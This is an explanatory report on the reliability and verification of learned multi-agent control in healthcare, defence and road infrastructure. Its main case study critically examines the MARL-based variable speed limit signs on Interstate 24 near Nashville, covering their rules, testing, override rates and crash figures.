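# Learned multi-agent control in healthcare, defence and smart-infrastructure robotics: reliability and verification requirements

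## What learned multi-agent control is and what it takes to show that it is reliable

Learned multi-agent control is software that an algorithm derives from data or simulation to steer several interacting machines, or a machine and a person working on the same task. Engineers set a goal and let the algorithm find behaviour that meets it, rather than specifying what each machine should do in each situation. The result is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands. Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, lists some of the uses researchers have proposed: teams of mobile robots in hospitals, cars that coordinate on the road, search and rescue, and help for soldiers and civilians in combat zones.

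Most of these remain proposals. In *Real World Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian (2025) attributes this to the algorithms typically needing millions of data samples, and to the time and memory they need typically growing exponentially with the number of agents. Even if training took less data and computation, a hospital or highway authority would still have to show that the resulting system will not hurt anyone. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop of about thirty specialists, Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) describe that problem as unresolved for autonomous systems in general.

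### Two robots at a corridor crossing

An agent is one decision-maker in a system of several, such as a robot that carries linen through a hospital. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Its reward is a number that scores each step, with points added for a delivery and taken off for a collision. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm improves the policy by trial and error. It tries actions, records the reward that follows, and shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over the long run. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn this way together, and each agent's reward also depends on what the others do.

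Now let a second robot approach the same crossing from the side. The usual mathematical description of the situation is a Markov game, which Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put forward as a way to model several adaptive agents at once. Following the definition in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026), the main parts are:

- a set of agents, here robots A and B;
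- a set of states s, each of which records everything relevant at one moment (both positions, both speeds, whether a bed blocks the corridor);
- a set of actions for each agent, here "go" and "wait";
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s turns into state s′ when the robots take the joint action a, since wheels slip and brakes vary;
- a reward function rᵢ(s, a) for each agent i.

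Suppose each of two robots, A and B, gets 10 points for crossing while the other waits, loses 1 point for waiting, and loses 100 points if they collide. If B goes with probability q, A can expect 10(1 − q) − 100q points from going and −1 from waiting, so going is better for A only when q is below 0.1. A's best action therefore depends on B's policy, and B's on A's. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the general point that each agent has its own long-run value, which depends on all the policies, and that there is no single number to optimise.

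Designers can restore a single number by giving the whole team one shared reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) covers this cooperative case. The robots can still fail to coordinate, because "A first, then B" and "B first, then A" earn the same total and are both optimal. If each robot picks its action from its own estimates, both may try to go first and meet in the middle.

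The same arithmetic shows why a penalty alone is a poor way to ensure safety. With 100 points off for a collision, going is the better choice even when nearly one attempt in ten ends in a crash. For waiting to be the better choice at a risk of one in a million, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 11 million points, and then the best policy would be to stand still whenever there was any doubt about B. Riley describes the main difficulty in the field as making a safety constraint strict enough to prevent harmful behaviour but loose enough to let the machines do their job.

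### Training together, acting apart

The most common way to train a team is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm can use information that no single robot will have once deployed. In one widely used version, each robot has a policy network that receives only that robot's observations. A second network, the critic, receives the full state and every robot's actions and estimates how much reward will follow. The algorithm adjusts each policy towards actions that the critic scores highly. Before deployment, the engineers discard the critic, and each robot acts on its own observations plus whatever messages the design allows.

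*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to cooperative MARL, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) finds the same in transport research. The approach is attractive for practical reasons. A central computer that steered every robot could in principle do better, since it would combine all their sensor readings. But it would need a fast, dependable link to each robot, and the number of joint observations and joint actions it had to handle would grow exponentially with the size of the team.

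Anyone who has to approve the system should know that the critic is discarded after training. It guided the training with a view of both corridors that existed only in the simulator. On the ward, robot A has its own sensors and perhaps a radio message from B, and no running component evaluates the two robots together. Amato notes that methods with a centralised critic often perform about as well as methods without one, and sometimes worse, so central training is not in itself evidence of better teamwork.

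Teams of similar robots commonly share their policy weights too, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Every robot runs a copy of the same network, and each robot's experience improves the policy they all use. Sharing weights saves a great deal of data and computing. Subramanian restricts it to cooperative teams of similar machines, although designers can give each copy an identity number so that the copies behave somewhat differently.

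While the agents are learning, each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents change their behaviour. As Littman pointed out, the single-agent picture can only treat other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Suppose B moves almost at random early in training, so A learns to wait. B then finds the crossing free every time and learns to drive straight through. If B later becomes cautious for some unrelated reason, A's earlier experience no longer matches B's behaviour. Waiting stops being useful, and A starts to go. Independent learners may never settle down for this reason, and Amato knows of no MARL algorithm that is guaranteed to reach the best joint policy when agents see only part of the state. Searching through all the joint policies is not feasible either. By his count, the number of joint policies for four agents with four actions, five possible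 observations and a ten-step memory has more than 23 million digits.

Engineers can end this drift by freezing the policies before deployment. A then faces a B with fixed behaviour, so results from testing the pair can still apply after deployment. But they apply only to that pair. A software update to B changes A's environment, so earlier evidence about A may no longer hold even if A is unchanged.

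### Why several agents are harder to assure than one

Ten robots on a floor with 100 positions have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations of positions. A computer that checked a million of them per second would need about three million years. If no two robots can share a position and the robots are interchangeable, about 17 trillion arrangements remain, which the same computer could check in about 200 days. Giving each robot ten possible speeds raises the total above 10²³. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* points out that dividing one large control problem among more agents need not increase the number of joint actions. For example, an action with 1,000 components has the same number of combinations whether one agent chooses them all or fifty agents choose twenty each. For fleets, the relevant case is adding robots, which does increase the number of combinations.

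Robots can also collide when each behaves as it was trained to. Suppose one team trains robot A with a cautious robot B, and another trains B with a cautious A. Each policy learns to go, since its partner nearly always waits. Both robots pass their tests, but when they meet in a corridor, both go and they collide. Testing the robots separately cannot reveal this fault, because it arises only when the two policies are combined. Amato reports the same criticism of methods that give each agent its own safety constraint, since safety in a cooperative task is usually a property of the team.

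If communication were instantaneous, free and noiseless, the robots could share every observation at every step, and the problem would reduce to central control. In a hospital basement, thick walls and lifts can delay or block messages. If two robots approach each other head-on, each moving at 1.5 metres per second and working from a message half a second old, their estimate of the gap is wrong by up to 1.5 metres. Lost contact comes up repeatedly in the eleven case studies that Farrell and colleagues collected. A drone that inspects underground mines has to retrace its path and land by itself if the signal fails. In a French Army challenge on teams of operators and robots, it is still an open question what can be guaranteed about a robot that backtracks on its own after losing its link.

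Robots that share weights also share defects. If ten robots carry the same network, a reflection from a polished floor that misleads one will mislead the others under the same light. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it undermines redundancy, the usual remedy for unreliable parts. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much the assumption of independent failures affects estimated reliability. They considered three separately written programs that vote on each output, where each program fails once in a million executions. At one execution per second, independent failures would give a system failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Without independence, the probability could be up to a million times higher, about 10⁻².

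Programs written by different people do not necessarily fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Copies of a single network are even less independent, since they produce the same output when given the same input. A vote among them protects against a broken sensor on one robot, but not against errors the network has learned.

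### Verification, validation, assurance

These three words often appear together, but their differences matter in every case that follows. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Suppose the specification for the crossing is that A and B are never inside it at the same time. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, might confirm this for a simplified map of the building. That would be formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every case in the model but none outside it.

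Validation means showing that the specification and the system fit the real use. Two robots that wait for each other forever satisfy the specification but block the route to the operating theatre. The specification needs a second clause requiring that each robot eventually gets across, and checking the system against the first clause would not have revealed this. The specification may also leave out a visitor with a wheelchair, who is not an agent in the model. Physical tests are one way to find such omissions. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris whose requirements had looked satisfactory in simulation. Work on a physical testbed exposed gaps between those requirements and what the hardware could do.

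Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that the system is safe enough for a defined use. It draws on proofs, tests and a statement of operating conditions, such as a particular floor, specified loads and lighting, and at most ten robots. Developers often present all of this in a safety case, a structured argument with its evidence attached. Farrell and colleagues consider it an open question how to combine results from different techniques into one defensible argument, and whether techniques applied to different parts of a system even check the same property.

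Explanations of what a learned policy does are part of this evidence, but people need them for different purposes. A regulator deciding on approval needs to predict when the robot will stop and where that rule breaks down. A good account of one past decision is of little use for this, because the regulator is concerned with situations that have not happened yet. A porter supervising ten robots during a shift needs a simple, immediate signal, such as a light that shows which robot is due to go first, early enough to step in. An investigator after a collision has time for detail and needs both robots' observations, the messages with their sending and arrival times, and the exact version of the weights. Because the critic is no longer present, no component has a record of the whole scene, and the investigator can reconstruct it only if every robot kept a log and their clocks agreed.

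An explanation that serves one of these people may be useless to the others. Some designers avoid the problem by not using machine learning for the critical part. DAISY, a prototype that helps with triage in English emergency departments, applies rules that clinicians specified, so staff can examine how it reached a suggestion. Staff make the final judgement.

### How much failure-free testing supports a claim

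One can test modest reliability claims by running the robots for a long time and counting the accidents. A short calculation gives the required running time.

Assume that failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is then e⁻ʳᵗ. A tester who has seen none would like to claim that the true rate is below r. By the usual convention the claim has 95% confidence if a system with rate r, or a worse one, would have got through the test at most one time in twenty. That gives

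e⁻ʳᵗ ≤ 0.05, and so t ≥ ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One robot, day and night | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | about 342,000 years | about 3,420 years |

A single failure during the test raises the amount of testing required from 3/r to about 4.7/r. If the engineers retrain the policy in response, strictly speaking they must restart the test from zero, because the retrained policy is a new one.

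Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, made the argument for software in aircraft, nuclear plants and similar settings, where designers had traditionally asked for failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per mission. They used the same constant-rate model. They observed that software does not wear out and its faults are present from the start, but its failures look random because of the stream of inputs from outside. They also examined whether engineers could save time by tracking how reliability improves as they remove bugs and extrapolating the trend. For six experimental programs, they calculated that the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

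Later specialists have not solved this problem. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that one can claim only relatively modest levels of reliability on scientific grounds. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at the highest of its safety integrity levels, but states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

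A fleet of 100 robots could support a claim of 10⁻⁵ after about four months of continuous running, but only if their hours can be added together. For that, every robot must run the same version of the policy on equivalent hardware, with no changes to the policy during the test. The hours must resemble future use, with the same mix of busy mornings and empty nights. Somebody must notice and record each failure, including near misses if the claim covers them. The robots' hours must also count as separate trials, which is difficult for multi-agent systems because a hundred robots in one building share the same floors and light and encounter each other. If the claim concerns the fleet as a whole, such as that it never gridlocks an emergency route, then 100 robots running together for an hour supply one hour of evidence. Twenty hospitals with five robots each would supply twenty hours of evidence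 in the same time, but only for fleets of five.

Operating hours from different robots can be added together because the robots run identical software, but this also means that a defect in the software is present in every robot. A larger fleet gathers evidence faster but also has more failures in a given period. At 10⁻⁵ failures per robot-hour, a single robot working continuously fails about once in eleven years, while a hundred robots produce a failure about every 1,000 hours, or roughly every six weeks.

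A thousand computers, each running a simulated ward at a thousand times real speed, would get through three billion hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli doubted that testers could speed up real-time software much, partly because somebody has to determine whether each output was correct. Learned control has made large amounts of simulated time more practical. Subramanian mentions that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, needed 200 years of play to learn, which is about 1.75 million hours. Those were training hours, with the policy changing throughout, but they show how much simulated time can now be generated. Testing in simulation gives a failure rate only for the simulator. If the simulator has no wet floors, for example, the tests can't show how the system handles them, however long they run. The difference between the simulator and the world, called the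 simulation gap, has to be measured in the world, in real time.

Developers can then either accept a claim that testing can support or add evidence other than failure counts. For a slow linen robot that stops on contact, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour may be good enough. Where it is not, designers can prove properties of the network or place a runtime safety filter between the policy and the motors. If the policy issues a dangerous command once in 10⁵ hours and the filter misses one such command in 10⁴, multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁹ per hour. This calculation is valid only if the policy and the filter fail independently, and Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible experiment can establish independence at that level.

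### Why good average performance is not enough

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward. Many "safe" variants only keep a policy's expected cost below a limit, and Amato points out that individual violations can still occur. This may be acceptable in a warehouse, where the savings on other boxes can cover the cost of a rare dropped one. In healthcare, infrastructure and defence, there are reasons not to accept rare failures in exchange for better average performance.

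In healthcare, the harm is often irreversible and falls on one person. If a surgical instrument cuts a patient's artery, its record of safe operations does not help that patient. Patients can consent to surgery, but they cannot judge a neural network or pull away while under anaesthesia.

People who use roads and bridges have mostly not chosen the risk. A driver who passes under a sign run by a learned controller may not know that the controller exists. A public body usually runs the system and must answer to courts and elected officials when a particular crash happens. Showing that crashes have fallen on average is only part of that answer. The body must also show who approved the system, on what evidence, and what the operators knew at the time.

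Defence systems also operate around bystanders and under accountable commanders, but they face an opponent as well. The calculation of failure-free hours assumes that inputs arrive as they did in the test. An adversary looks for inputs on which the policy fails, jams the radio links that the team depends on, and repeats whatever works against every machine with the same weights. The failure rate r is then no longer constant, and failure-free hours flown over a test range do not bound it.

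## Speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 near Nashville

Interstate 24 carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day between Murfreesboro and Nashville, Tennessee. On weekday mornings its traffic breaks into stop-and-go waves, and drivers at motorway speed come upon slow queues with little warning. Since 20 June 2023, overhead signs along 17 miles of it have shown variable speed limits, which drop ahead of a queue so that drivers reach it more slowly. On 8 March 2024 a learned policy took over setting the limits. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first field deployment of MARL for this purpose.

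This system therefore has several learned agents in public service. Its policy has less direct power than one that moves a robot arm, because each driver decides how to respond to the posted limit. A wrong limit can still hurt people, since a driver may get no warning of a queue, or some drivers may brake for a limit that those behind them ignore.

### One policy for 67 signs

Each sign is an agent. There are 34 westbound, towards Nashville, and 33 eastbound, about half a mile apart. Every 30 seconds the policy sets each sign's limit from five numbers:

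- the average traffic speed at the sign's own radar sensor, which usually stands a little further down the road;
- the occupancy there, meaning the share of time that vehicles cover the detection point;
- the speed at the sensor of the next sign upstream, which drivers pass earlier;
- the occupancy at that upstream sensor;
- the limit that the next sign downstream is about to show.

The policy then picks a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. All 67 signs use the same network and weights. The system runs them in order from the downstream end, so that each sign's input can include its downstream neighbour's choice. No sign receives data from beyond that neighbour, so information about a queue three miles ahead reaches a driver only if it is relayed from sign to sign.

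The inputs are also slightly old because the software averages radar readings over 90 seconds to smooth out noise. A car at 70 mph travels 1.75 miles in that time, more than three times the distance between signs.

Each agent's reward at each step is a weighted sum, r = wₐrₐ + wₛrₛ + wₘrₘ. The adaptability term rₐ penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term rₛ rewards limits that fall smoothly on the approach to a queue, and the mobility term rₘ rewards high limits when the road is clear. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, none of the terms counts crashes. The designers assumed that smooth, timely reductions would prevent crashes, which only data from the road can confirm.

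### From eight simulated signs to a motorway

The team trained the agents in TransModeler, which simulates individual vehicles. The training road was a seven-mile, four-lane stretch modelled on the westbound carriageway, with one busy slip road where traffic merged. In the first simulated hour, 1,850 vehicles arrived per lane, enough to cause a queue. In the second hour, half as many arrived, so that the queue could clear. Eight signs stood upstream of the merge, a number the team chose by trial and error to balance learning results against the amount of computation. The team assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although those drivers also slow the cars behind them.

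Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), a form of centralised training that keeps each change to the policy small. They chose it because it trains stably and has few settings to tune. They then ran the trained policy, without retraining, on a simulation of the westbound 17 miles with 34 signs, several bottlenecks and various rates of driver compliance. Extending it to 67 real signs required no change to the network, because each sign's copy takes the same five inputs however many signs there are.

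*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also measures part of the gap between simulation and reality. It compares 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs with 1,000 from each of ten real rush hours, using the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least amount of shifting needed to turn one set of readings into another. Simulated runs closely resembled each other, real days differed more among themselves, and the distance between simulation and reality was larger than either. The policy therefore works on inputs that differ measurably from its training data. The team calls it robust to the difference because other software seldom has to correct it on the road, but this argument depends on which errors that software can catch.

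### Four rules outside the network

The federal manual for road signs permits a drop of at most 10 mph between neighbouring signs that announce a slowdown. The safety term in the reward encouraged the policy to follow this rule, but the trained policy could still break it. The engineers therefore added action masking, which removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one. A sign cannot show a limit more than 10 mph above that of the next sign downstream. If the downstream sign shows 40 mph, the policy can choose only 30, 40 or 50 mph.

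If one sign shows 30 mph, the next three upstream can show at most 40, 50 and 60 mph. Drivers pass them in the reverse order, so they see the first reduced limit at least a mile and a half before the 30 mph sign. Because the signs update one after another within a single cycle, the whole sequence can appear in one cycle. The mask does not restrict limits that rise in the direction of travel.

The next correction is speed matching, which keeps posted limits close to the speed of traffic. The traffic centre wants limits it can easily explain to motorists, even if that rules out cleverer ways to break up traffic waves. Nobody has to interpret the network to explain a limit close to the speed drivers see on their dashboards. The correction applies in two situations. When the policy picks 30, the software posts the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of ten, but no more than 10 mph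 above the downstream sign. With traffic at 43 mph and a downstream sign at 40, a choice of 30 becomes 50. When the policy picks 70 although occupancy is above a set threshold, the software again posts the rounded-up speed.

Under the published formula, speed matching allows a 30 mph limit only when the average speed at the sensor is already below 30 mph. If the policy selects 30 mph before a queue reaches the sensor, the software raises the limit, so drivers do not see the 30 mph warning in advance.

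The remaining two rules are local. Some stretches have a permanent maximum of 65 or 55 mph, and operators can set lower maximums for roadworks, so the software cuts any higher limit to the local maximum. Tennessee also does not want a single sign to show a higher limit than the signs immediately before and after it, a pattern the engineers call a bounce. Limits of 30, 60 and 50 in the direction of travel become 30, 50 and 50, because the middle sign takes the higher of its neighbours' limits.

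### Whether a later correction can undo an earlier one

These corrections run one after another. The last one to enforce the 10 mph rule comes early in the sequence, so later corrections might break the rule.

After masking and speed matching, the rule holds along the whole line of signs. This is because speed matching applies the 10 mph cap when it handles a 30 mph limit, and in its other case it can only lower a 70 mph limit that has already passed the mask.

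Applying each sign's local maximum after the mask can break the limit on the drop in speed between adjacent signs. Suppose the road is clear and a sign with a maximum of 55 mph stands just downstream of one with a maximum of 70. The policy selects 70 for both, which the mask allows. The software then cuts the downstream sign to 55, creating a drop of 15 mph, and no later step applies the mask again. A sign with a maximum of 65 between the two would prevent the problem, but the published descriptions do not give the order of the local limits. An operator who caps one sign at 50 for roadworks would produce a drop of 20 mph if the sign upstream still showed 70.

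Even if the federal rule covers only signs that announce slow traffic, and not ordinary speed zones on a clear road, the same 15 mph difference can occur when traffic is slowing. For example, the policy may pick 60 and 70 mph for two neighbouring signs, and the local maximum then lowers the first to 55. Applying each local maximum before the next sign upstream is set would prevent this.

The bounce correction published in 2025 cannot break the 10 mph rule. It only lowers the middle sign, never below either neighbour, and by at most 10 mph if the rule already held. The 2024 paper's formula instead gives the middle sign the lower of its neighbours' limits. This changes 30, 60, 50 to 30, 30, 50, which could put a 30 mph sign over traffic moving at 55 mph and so defeat speed matching. It can also create a new bounce by changing 30, 60, 50, 40 to 30, 30, 50, 40, where the 50 is now higher than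 both its neighbours. Neither publication explains the change in formula.

SmartWay CS, the traffic centre's own software, further checks that the proposed limits violate no constraint before posting them. This check would catch the 70-to-55 drop if it includes the 10 mph rule between all neighbouring signs. Zhang and colleagues do not say which constraints it tests, or whether drivers see the previous limits, the default maximum or blank signs when a set of limits fails.

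An engineer could settle most of these questions by formal verification without analysing the neural network, because the corrections are short, fixed formulas that act on whatever the network outputs. Three neighbouring signs with five possible limits have only 125 combinations, and a program could test all of them, under every arrangement of local limits, almost instantly. The proof would cover the form of the posted limits but not whether 50 was the right limit for that traffic, which none of the four rules addresses.

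### How a new version reaches the road

The policy runs inside the Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System (AI-DSS), software that links it to the radar data and to SmartWay CS. Vanderbilt University and the Tennessee Department of Transportation keep five separate copies of this software for different purposes. Developers debug a new version against live data in the first copy. The new version then runs open-loop in the second copy for about a month, which means it processes the live radar stream but its output does not reach the signs. The team watches the limits it would have posted. The learned policy ran this way from January 2024 until it went live in March.

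The state then runs user acceptance testing, connecting the new version to the current SmartWay CS and going through a checklist of responses. The version moves to the production system that controls the signs only after this step. A mirror copy at Vanderbilt lets the team monitor the production system and respond quickly to disruptions. By December 2024 the team had taken 16 releases through this process.

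Running a policy open-loop, while another algorithm sets the signs, exposes it to real sensor faults, weather and crashes at no risk to drivers. It does not show how traffic would react to the policy's own speed limits, because drivers are responding to the other algorithm's limits. For example, a low limit might make traffic bunch up, which could lead the policy to set a still lower limit. This feedback loop would not appear until the policy controls the signs.

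The 16 releases included refinements to the control algorithm and new data feeds, so the months on the road were not one continuous test of a single policy. It is unclear whether the policy also changes between releases. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), the system now learns from real-world data, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe a policy that learned in simulation and is changed through tested releases. The pre-release testing covers the policy on the road only if Zhang and colleagues' description is correct.

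Zhang and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the system was still operating, and the state's July 2025 report lists the AI-DSS as in full-time use. *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), a federal summary from the U.S. Department of Transportation, repeats the state's results but does not give the system's current status. The system probably continued operating after mid-2025, but these sources do not document it.

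### What the 98% leaves out

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy operates "up to 98% of the time" and that the other corrections override it the rest of the time. The figure comes from 34 million decisions between March and September 2024 and excludes the signs with lower local limits. The table gives the share of decisions that the signs displayed without correction.

| Direction and time | All signs | Only signs with a 70 mph maximum |
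|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Leaving out the six of 34 westbound signs that have lower limits is defensible. The policy was trained on a road where every sign could show 70 mph, so it keeps choosing 70 where the maximum is 55, and the software lowers it every time. By simple division, the software corrected about nine in ten of the decisions for these six signs. These corrections are routine and are not evidence that the policy handles traffic badly. However, the designer's simplifying assumption that all agents are alike is wrong for about a sixth of the westbound signs, and a fixed rule compensates for it continuously.

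The all-day average also obscures how the policy performs in heavy traffic, because it includes hours such as 3 a.m., when the right limit is nearly always 70 mph and the policy chooses it. In the eastbound afternoon peak, when the signs matter most, the software changed more than one decision in eight, even at the 70 mph signs.

The 98% counts decisions after masking. If the network ranked 70 mph highest, but the mask removed that option and the software chose 50 mph instead, the decision still counts as the policy's own. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often this happens, so readers cannot tell from the table how often the network alone would have broken the 10 mph rule.

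An override rate measures how often an output broke one of the written rules. It is useful for finding a mismatch between training and use, as it did with the local limits, and a sudden jump after a release is a good reason to investigate. But it is weak evidence of safety or danger, because a correction may be harmless, like the cut from 70 to 55 on an empty road, and the most dangerous error may trigger no correction. For example, the limits can satisfy all four rules even when a sign shows 50 and traffic just past it has slowed to a crawl.

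### Warnings that came and warnings that did not

A separate test by Zhang and colleagues measured how reliably the signs' limits warned drivers of slow traffic ahead. The team reconstructed typical journeys on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 using data from I-24 MOTION, a research system whose 276 cameras track individual vehicles along four miles of the road. If a car slowed below 30 mph between two signs, the first sign should have shown 30 when the car passed it. The learned policy met this standard 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the older rule-based algorithm, which calculated limits from the same radar data without posting them. False warnings were similarly rare, at 1.6% for the learned policy and 1.7% for the older algorithm.

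This comparison is the best evidence in favour of the learned policy itself, since it uses the same mornings for both algorithms. It is slightly flawed because traffic had already reacted to the learned policy's limits but not to the other algorithm's. It also covers only seven westbound signs in one month.

The learned policy still missed about one warning in nine. Its success rate appeared to be 98.0% when the team scored it against the radar data it used for control, so testing a controller against its own sensors can overstate its performance. When the team fed it camera data instead, its success rate as measured by the cameras rose to 94.0%. Nearly half of the missed warnings therefore came from coarse inputs, and better sensing would remove them without changing the network.

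The policy also reacts to unexpected congestion within a minute of its start on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based algorithm. Reports in the traffic centre's database came more than nine minutes after the start. Some staff now watch the signs for low limits at unusual times and places, then point a camera there. If the policy misses a queue, it therefore fails to alert these staff as well as drivers.

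### Crashes before and after

Published crash figures vary, and some come from the same data. Zhang and colleagues report the largest fall, a preliminary 26%, in their abstract. Their detailed results compare the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after. They call a sign active when it shows a speed limit below its maximum. Crashes near active signs fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, or 14%, while those near inactive signs rose from 23.6 to 26.5, or 12%.

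They do not show how they derived the 26%, but it is the sum of those two percentages. Presumably, they took crashes near inactive signs as the general trend and found that the change near active signs was 26 percentage points better. The more usual method of comparing the two ratios gives about 24%. The state's final report gives the 14% instead, which is a more cautious reading of the same monthly numbers and not a later correction.

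The two groups together had 42.0 crashes a month before the signs and 42.3 after. Traffic grew by 6.6%, so the risk per vehicle fell a little. But the claim of a 14% fall depends on how the team sorted crashes into the two groups. There were no signs in the first year, so the team ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when signs would have been active. A separate University of Tennessee study, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), found the older radar data too limited to fully represent traffic before the signs. If the old data put too many crashes in the active group, the table would show a fall in that group and a rise in the other even if the signs had prevented no crashes.

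The dates are also a problem, because the learned policy controlled the signs for only the last 104 days of that second year. Fixed rules controlled them for the other 262 days.

The Tennessee Department of Transportation's breakdown by phase comes closer to testing the learned policy. It compares each phase with the average for the same months in earlier years. Primary crashes are those that did not result from an earlier crash.

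| Phase | Primary crashes, earlier average | Primary crashes, during phase | Change | Change in crash cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs on, before the AI-DSS (June–Sept 2023) | 448 | 369 | −18% | −30% |
| AI-DSS with fixed rules (Sept 2023–Feb 2024) | 827 | 822 | −1% | −18% |
| AI-DSS with the learned policy (March–Dec 2024) | 1,528 | 1,283 | −16% | +14% |

The largest fall, shown in the first row, came before the AI-DSS was in control, so the last two rows do not establish that the learned policy made the difference. The phases also cover different seasons and have no comparison road, so ordinary variation between years may explain much of the pattern.

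The reported $32 million rise in crash cost is also puzzling. The department attributes it mainly to serious-injury crashes, which rose from 27 to 30, while fatal crashes fell from 9 to 8. At the department's rates of $1.25 million for a serious-injury crash and $13.2 million for a fatal one, those changes should have lowered the total by about $9 million. Either crashes with less serious injuries became much more common or one of the figures is wrong.

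Gu and Han found that suspected serious-injury crashes fell by 18.1% after the signs went live. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary, *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026), mistakenly gives this as the fall in all crashes. Crashes with only property damage, usually the most common kind, fell by just 3.8%. The state's evaluation shows annual serious injuries rising from 31 to 33, and a 50% fall in secondary crashes, compared with 13.8% in Gu and Han's study. The results may differ partly because Tennessee records crashes in several databases, and Gu and Han point out that nobody has fully reconciled the differences between them. Over about five months, for example, the traffic centre's database contained only 56% of the crashes that the camera system detected.

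Westbound journeys, towards Nashville, became slower. In Gu and Han's data, the average westbound peak trip took 26.1 minutes in the year to June 2022 and 29.7 minutes in the following year, both before the signs. The average was 32.5 minutes in the first year with signs and 31.4 in the second. The signs may not be the cause, because the rise began before them and westbound traffic grew by about 10%. But congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, which Gu and Han think is probably due to the signs' cautious settings.

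### Two benefit-cost ratios

The state calculated that the project returns $4.98 for each dollar spent, while Gu and Han calculated $1.13. Both figures are the value of benefits over the project's life divided by its cost.

In the state's calculation, crashes on Interstate 24 fell by 2% after the signs were introduced, while crashes on two nearby motorways rose by 13%. The evaluators treated the difference as crashes prevented, separately for each level of injury. This is better than a plain before-and-after comparison because it allows for a general rise in crashes around Nashville. They valued the prevented crashes at $29.8 million a year. They then added the value of shorter delays, subtracted running costs and discounted over 15 years at 3.1%, which gave a present value of $371 million, against a capital cost of $74.5 million.

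Of that $29.8 million, $13.2 million is the value of preventing one fatal crash a year. There were 22 fatal crashes in the two and a half years before the signs, or 8.8 a year, and 8 in the year after. Rounding turned the difference into a whole crash. Without it, the ratio would be about 2.8. A difference of one fatal crash in a year could easily be due to chance, so the estimate is much less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

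Gu and Han estimated crash savings at $10.1 million a year and assumed a ten-year life and a 7% discount rate. Applying that life and discount rate to the state's figures would lower 4.98 to about 3.1. The rest of the gap comes mostly from their lower estimate of crash savings and from differences in what the two teams counted.

Neither ratio measures the return on machine learning. The AI-DSS cost $5.8 million, about 8% of the state's total, and most of the rest went on building signs, sensors and other roadside equipment. For the period after the signs were introduced, the state's calculation also used a year that fell mostly before the learned policy went live.

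### How much of the effect belongs to the learned policy

Variable speed limits can reduce crashes even when no learned policy sets them. Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which injury crashes fell by 18% and rear-end collisions by 20% after variable-limit signs went up. On Interstate 24, the variable limits arrived at the same time as lane-control signs, and the wider project also included longer ramps and emergency pull-offs. Any of these could account for a fall in crashes after June 2023. There is evidence that the learned policy warns more reliably and reacts sooner than the rules it replaced. This could reasonably be expected to reduce crashes, but no published comparison has shown that it does.

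The state would not switch the signs off just to measure their effect, because it did not want to deprive the public of possible benefits. It could have made a better comparison by alternating the learned policy and the fixed rules week by week, and drivers would still have had variable limits throughout.

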